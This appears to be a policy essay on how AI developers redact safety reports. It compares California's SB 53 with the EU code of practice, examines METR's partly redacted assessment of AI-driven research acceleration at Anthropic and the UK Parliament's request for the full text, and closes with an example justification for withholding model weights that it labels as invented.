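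The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets different disclosure rules for the regulator and the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, their full safety framework and a full report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They may redact these documents only if national security law requires it. The public gets summaries only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

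| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary commitment |
| What the public gets | The framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What the developer may remove | Whatever it must protect for one of the listed reasons | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
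| Public explanation of each removal | Required as far as secrecy allows | Not required |
| Who holds the full text | The developer, for five years | The AI Office and the developer |

Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The act separately requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Californians learn more about what has been redacted, while European officials are better able to judge whether the redactions are justified. A stronger rule would combine the two approaches by requiring the company to explain each redaction to the public and a regulator with the full text to check the explanation.

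### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, outsiders had unusually close access to Anthropic's confidential information, though they could publish only some of what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The arrangement was voluntary.

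Three weeks earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". This is a form of controlled access in which the approved reader also reports to everyone else.

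The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

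METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

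METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

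California's redaction rule probably does not apply here, since METR wrote and published the assessment itself. But METR had negotiated similar terms, which let it tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. The assessment also included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

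These terms were better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of Anthropic's safety case under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those the company finds acceptable.

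METR has sometimes checked redactions as well as being subject to them. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and its review covered the redactions for the public version. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, METR says it did not review whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate. An evaluator who has seen the full text therefore does not necessarily agree with what the company removed.

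### What a reader can conclude

A reader of the November assessment can reasonably conclude that a competent outside group saw extensive internal data and believes that research at Anthropic has sped up substantially. Anthropic broadly agrees, but its agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because a company that warns about the speed of AI may also benefit when investors think it is moving fast. The public benchmark analysis adds some independent support, but on its own it is compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

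Readers cannot check why METR settled on about two. The assessment that no bottleneck is in sight is even harder to judge, although it may matter more for the future. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. A reader who suspects that a compute shortage will soon slow progress cannot find out how METR considered that possibility.

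METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers who cannot see this evidence therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, on a question where other experts might have disagreed.

Ajeya Cotra of METR drew this distinction before the assessment came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust evaluators' scientific judgement. Publishing the evidence lets other companies copy good safety practices and lets independent scientists join the debate. It also exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company they assess. The November assessment did not come close to this standard,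 but Cotra thought METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came fairly close, since a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could.

### The public and private risk reports

There is some evidence that a public summary can be more reassuring than the text behind it. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

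The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a different impression than the full report would have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A difference of a few hundredths matters when a company's safety policy depends on a threshold, and a reader needed access to both versions to notice it.

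### Whether Anthropic had to redact so much

Part of Anthropic's case for redaction is strong. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power devoted to each area and forecasts for a future model. A rival could use these to decide where to spend its own money. Anthropic might not have given METR this access without a right to redact, and the public would then have had only Anthropic's word.

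However, the reason Anthropic gave covers two harms. Helping competitors costs Anthropic money, and it may also make AI development faster and more dangerous for everyone. The company has called for the industry to slow down, so the second concern may well be sincere. But both harms would justify the same redactions, and an outsider cannot tell how many redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone. If faster progress is the danger, it is also hard to see why only other developers' progress should count as dangerous.

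The British Parliament has tested whether a milder restriction is possible. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for science and business, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment or an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same general reason for all the redactions. White accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

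Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because Anthropic's objection is about rivals and a committee of MPs does not train AI models. The assessment could leak, and most MPs could not interpret the data without help, but Anthropic could address both problems by letting a few technical advisers read it without taking copies. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, could also read the assessment and report to the committee. Anthropic would need to explain why even that is too risky.

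The committee may struggle to enforce a demand against an American company. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should ask for the full assessment, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which would be stronger than a request. Neither step would let independent scientists check the work, so Anthropic should also say when it will reconsider the redactions. Measurements from the summer of 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor in two years, but they would still help researchers judge whether METR was right.

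### A model justification

A sentence such as "we are withholding the weights for safety reasons" gives a reviewer little to check. The water team could write a testable justification in about 150 words. The facts in this version are invented.

> The project is withholding the weights of its flaw-finding model. Criminals who lack the skill to find flaws in control software could use the weights to break into water-treatment plants. In tests on 40 simulated plants, the model found a usable flaw in 31, while GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, found one in 9. The project considered releasing a weaker version, but a day of further training restored that version's abilities. Requiring users to register before downloading the weights would not stop them from passing on copies. Plant operators and approved researchers may query the model on the university's server, and the project will answer applications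 for access within 30 days. Two engineers from another university, who have no stake in the project, repeated the tests. Both agreed that the weights should stay closed for now, though one thought the risk to modern plants was small. The project will review this decision on 1 June 2027, or earlier if a public model matches these results.
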